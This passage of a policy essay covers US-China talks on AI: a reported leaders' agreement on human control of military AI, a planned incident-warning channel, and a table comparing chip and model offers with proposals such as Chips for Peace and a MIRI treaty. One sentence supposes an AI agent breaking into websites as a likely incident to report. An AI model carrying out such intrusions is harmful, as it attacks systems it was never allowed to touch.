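The presidents met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions. No written statement included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. The reported agreement goes further than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but like that statement, it limits only how militaries use AI.

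The plans for the dialogue are modest. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely reason to use the incident channel. Each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would have to agree on which to share.

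In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, calls on China and the United States to define what counts as a major risk, set deadlines for reporting incidents and decide what happens if one side fails to report.

A working channel for warnings between the two governments could make outside attempts less dangerous without reducing their number. A warning from one country could let developers in the other fix a flaw they share. But to send a warning, a government would have to admit an embarrassing failure to its main rival, and it might reveal how advanced its models are.

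### Technology without restraint

The table compares the current offers with the two main proposals.

| Offer | What a state gets | Limits on its own frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| US export program | Chips, models, applications, loans | None, though security and export rules apply |
| Pax Silica | A place in an American-led supply chain | None |
| China's proposals | Training, technology, a larger role for the UN | None that are binding |
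| US-China dialogue | Testing methods, warnings of incidents | None so far |
| Chips for Peace (proposed) | Access to AI, possibly chips or cash | Common safety standards |
| MIRI treaty (proposed) | Security, access to permitted AI | A ban on large training runs |

The current offers are mostly technology sales or talks. They may make a later bargain harder, because countries that can buy chips and models without accepting limits won't accept limits to get them. The United States could still attach conditions to future shipments, since buyers will need newer chips every few years. It would have the most leverage over countries with no other supplier.

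China is the hardest case. According to VOA, Trump has made clear that he doesn't want to share the American lead with China, so the United States is not offering access to its best models. Chips may not be much of an inducement either. TechRadar reports that Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build up its own chip industry. But conflicting American and Chinese rules on where those chips may run could also explain the low orders, so Chinese developers might still want better chips.

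The most valuable thing the United States could offer China is probably a verified limit on American developers, which China can't get by building its own AI. In the earlier example, the offer to China was worth 40 and needed to be worth more than 250. If an agreement limiting both countries made China 25 percentage points less likely overall to be dominated, that alone would add 250 to the offer's value. But the United States isn't proposing such an agreement. The Straits Times reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said a grand bargain or arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

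O'Keefe leaves open whether China should join Chips for Peace, but thinks that if China succeeded in making its own advanced chips, the plan would be much weaker without China as a member. The United States would then have less to withhold from China, and other countries could buy chips from a supplier that didn't ask them to regulate anything.
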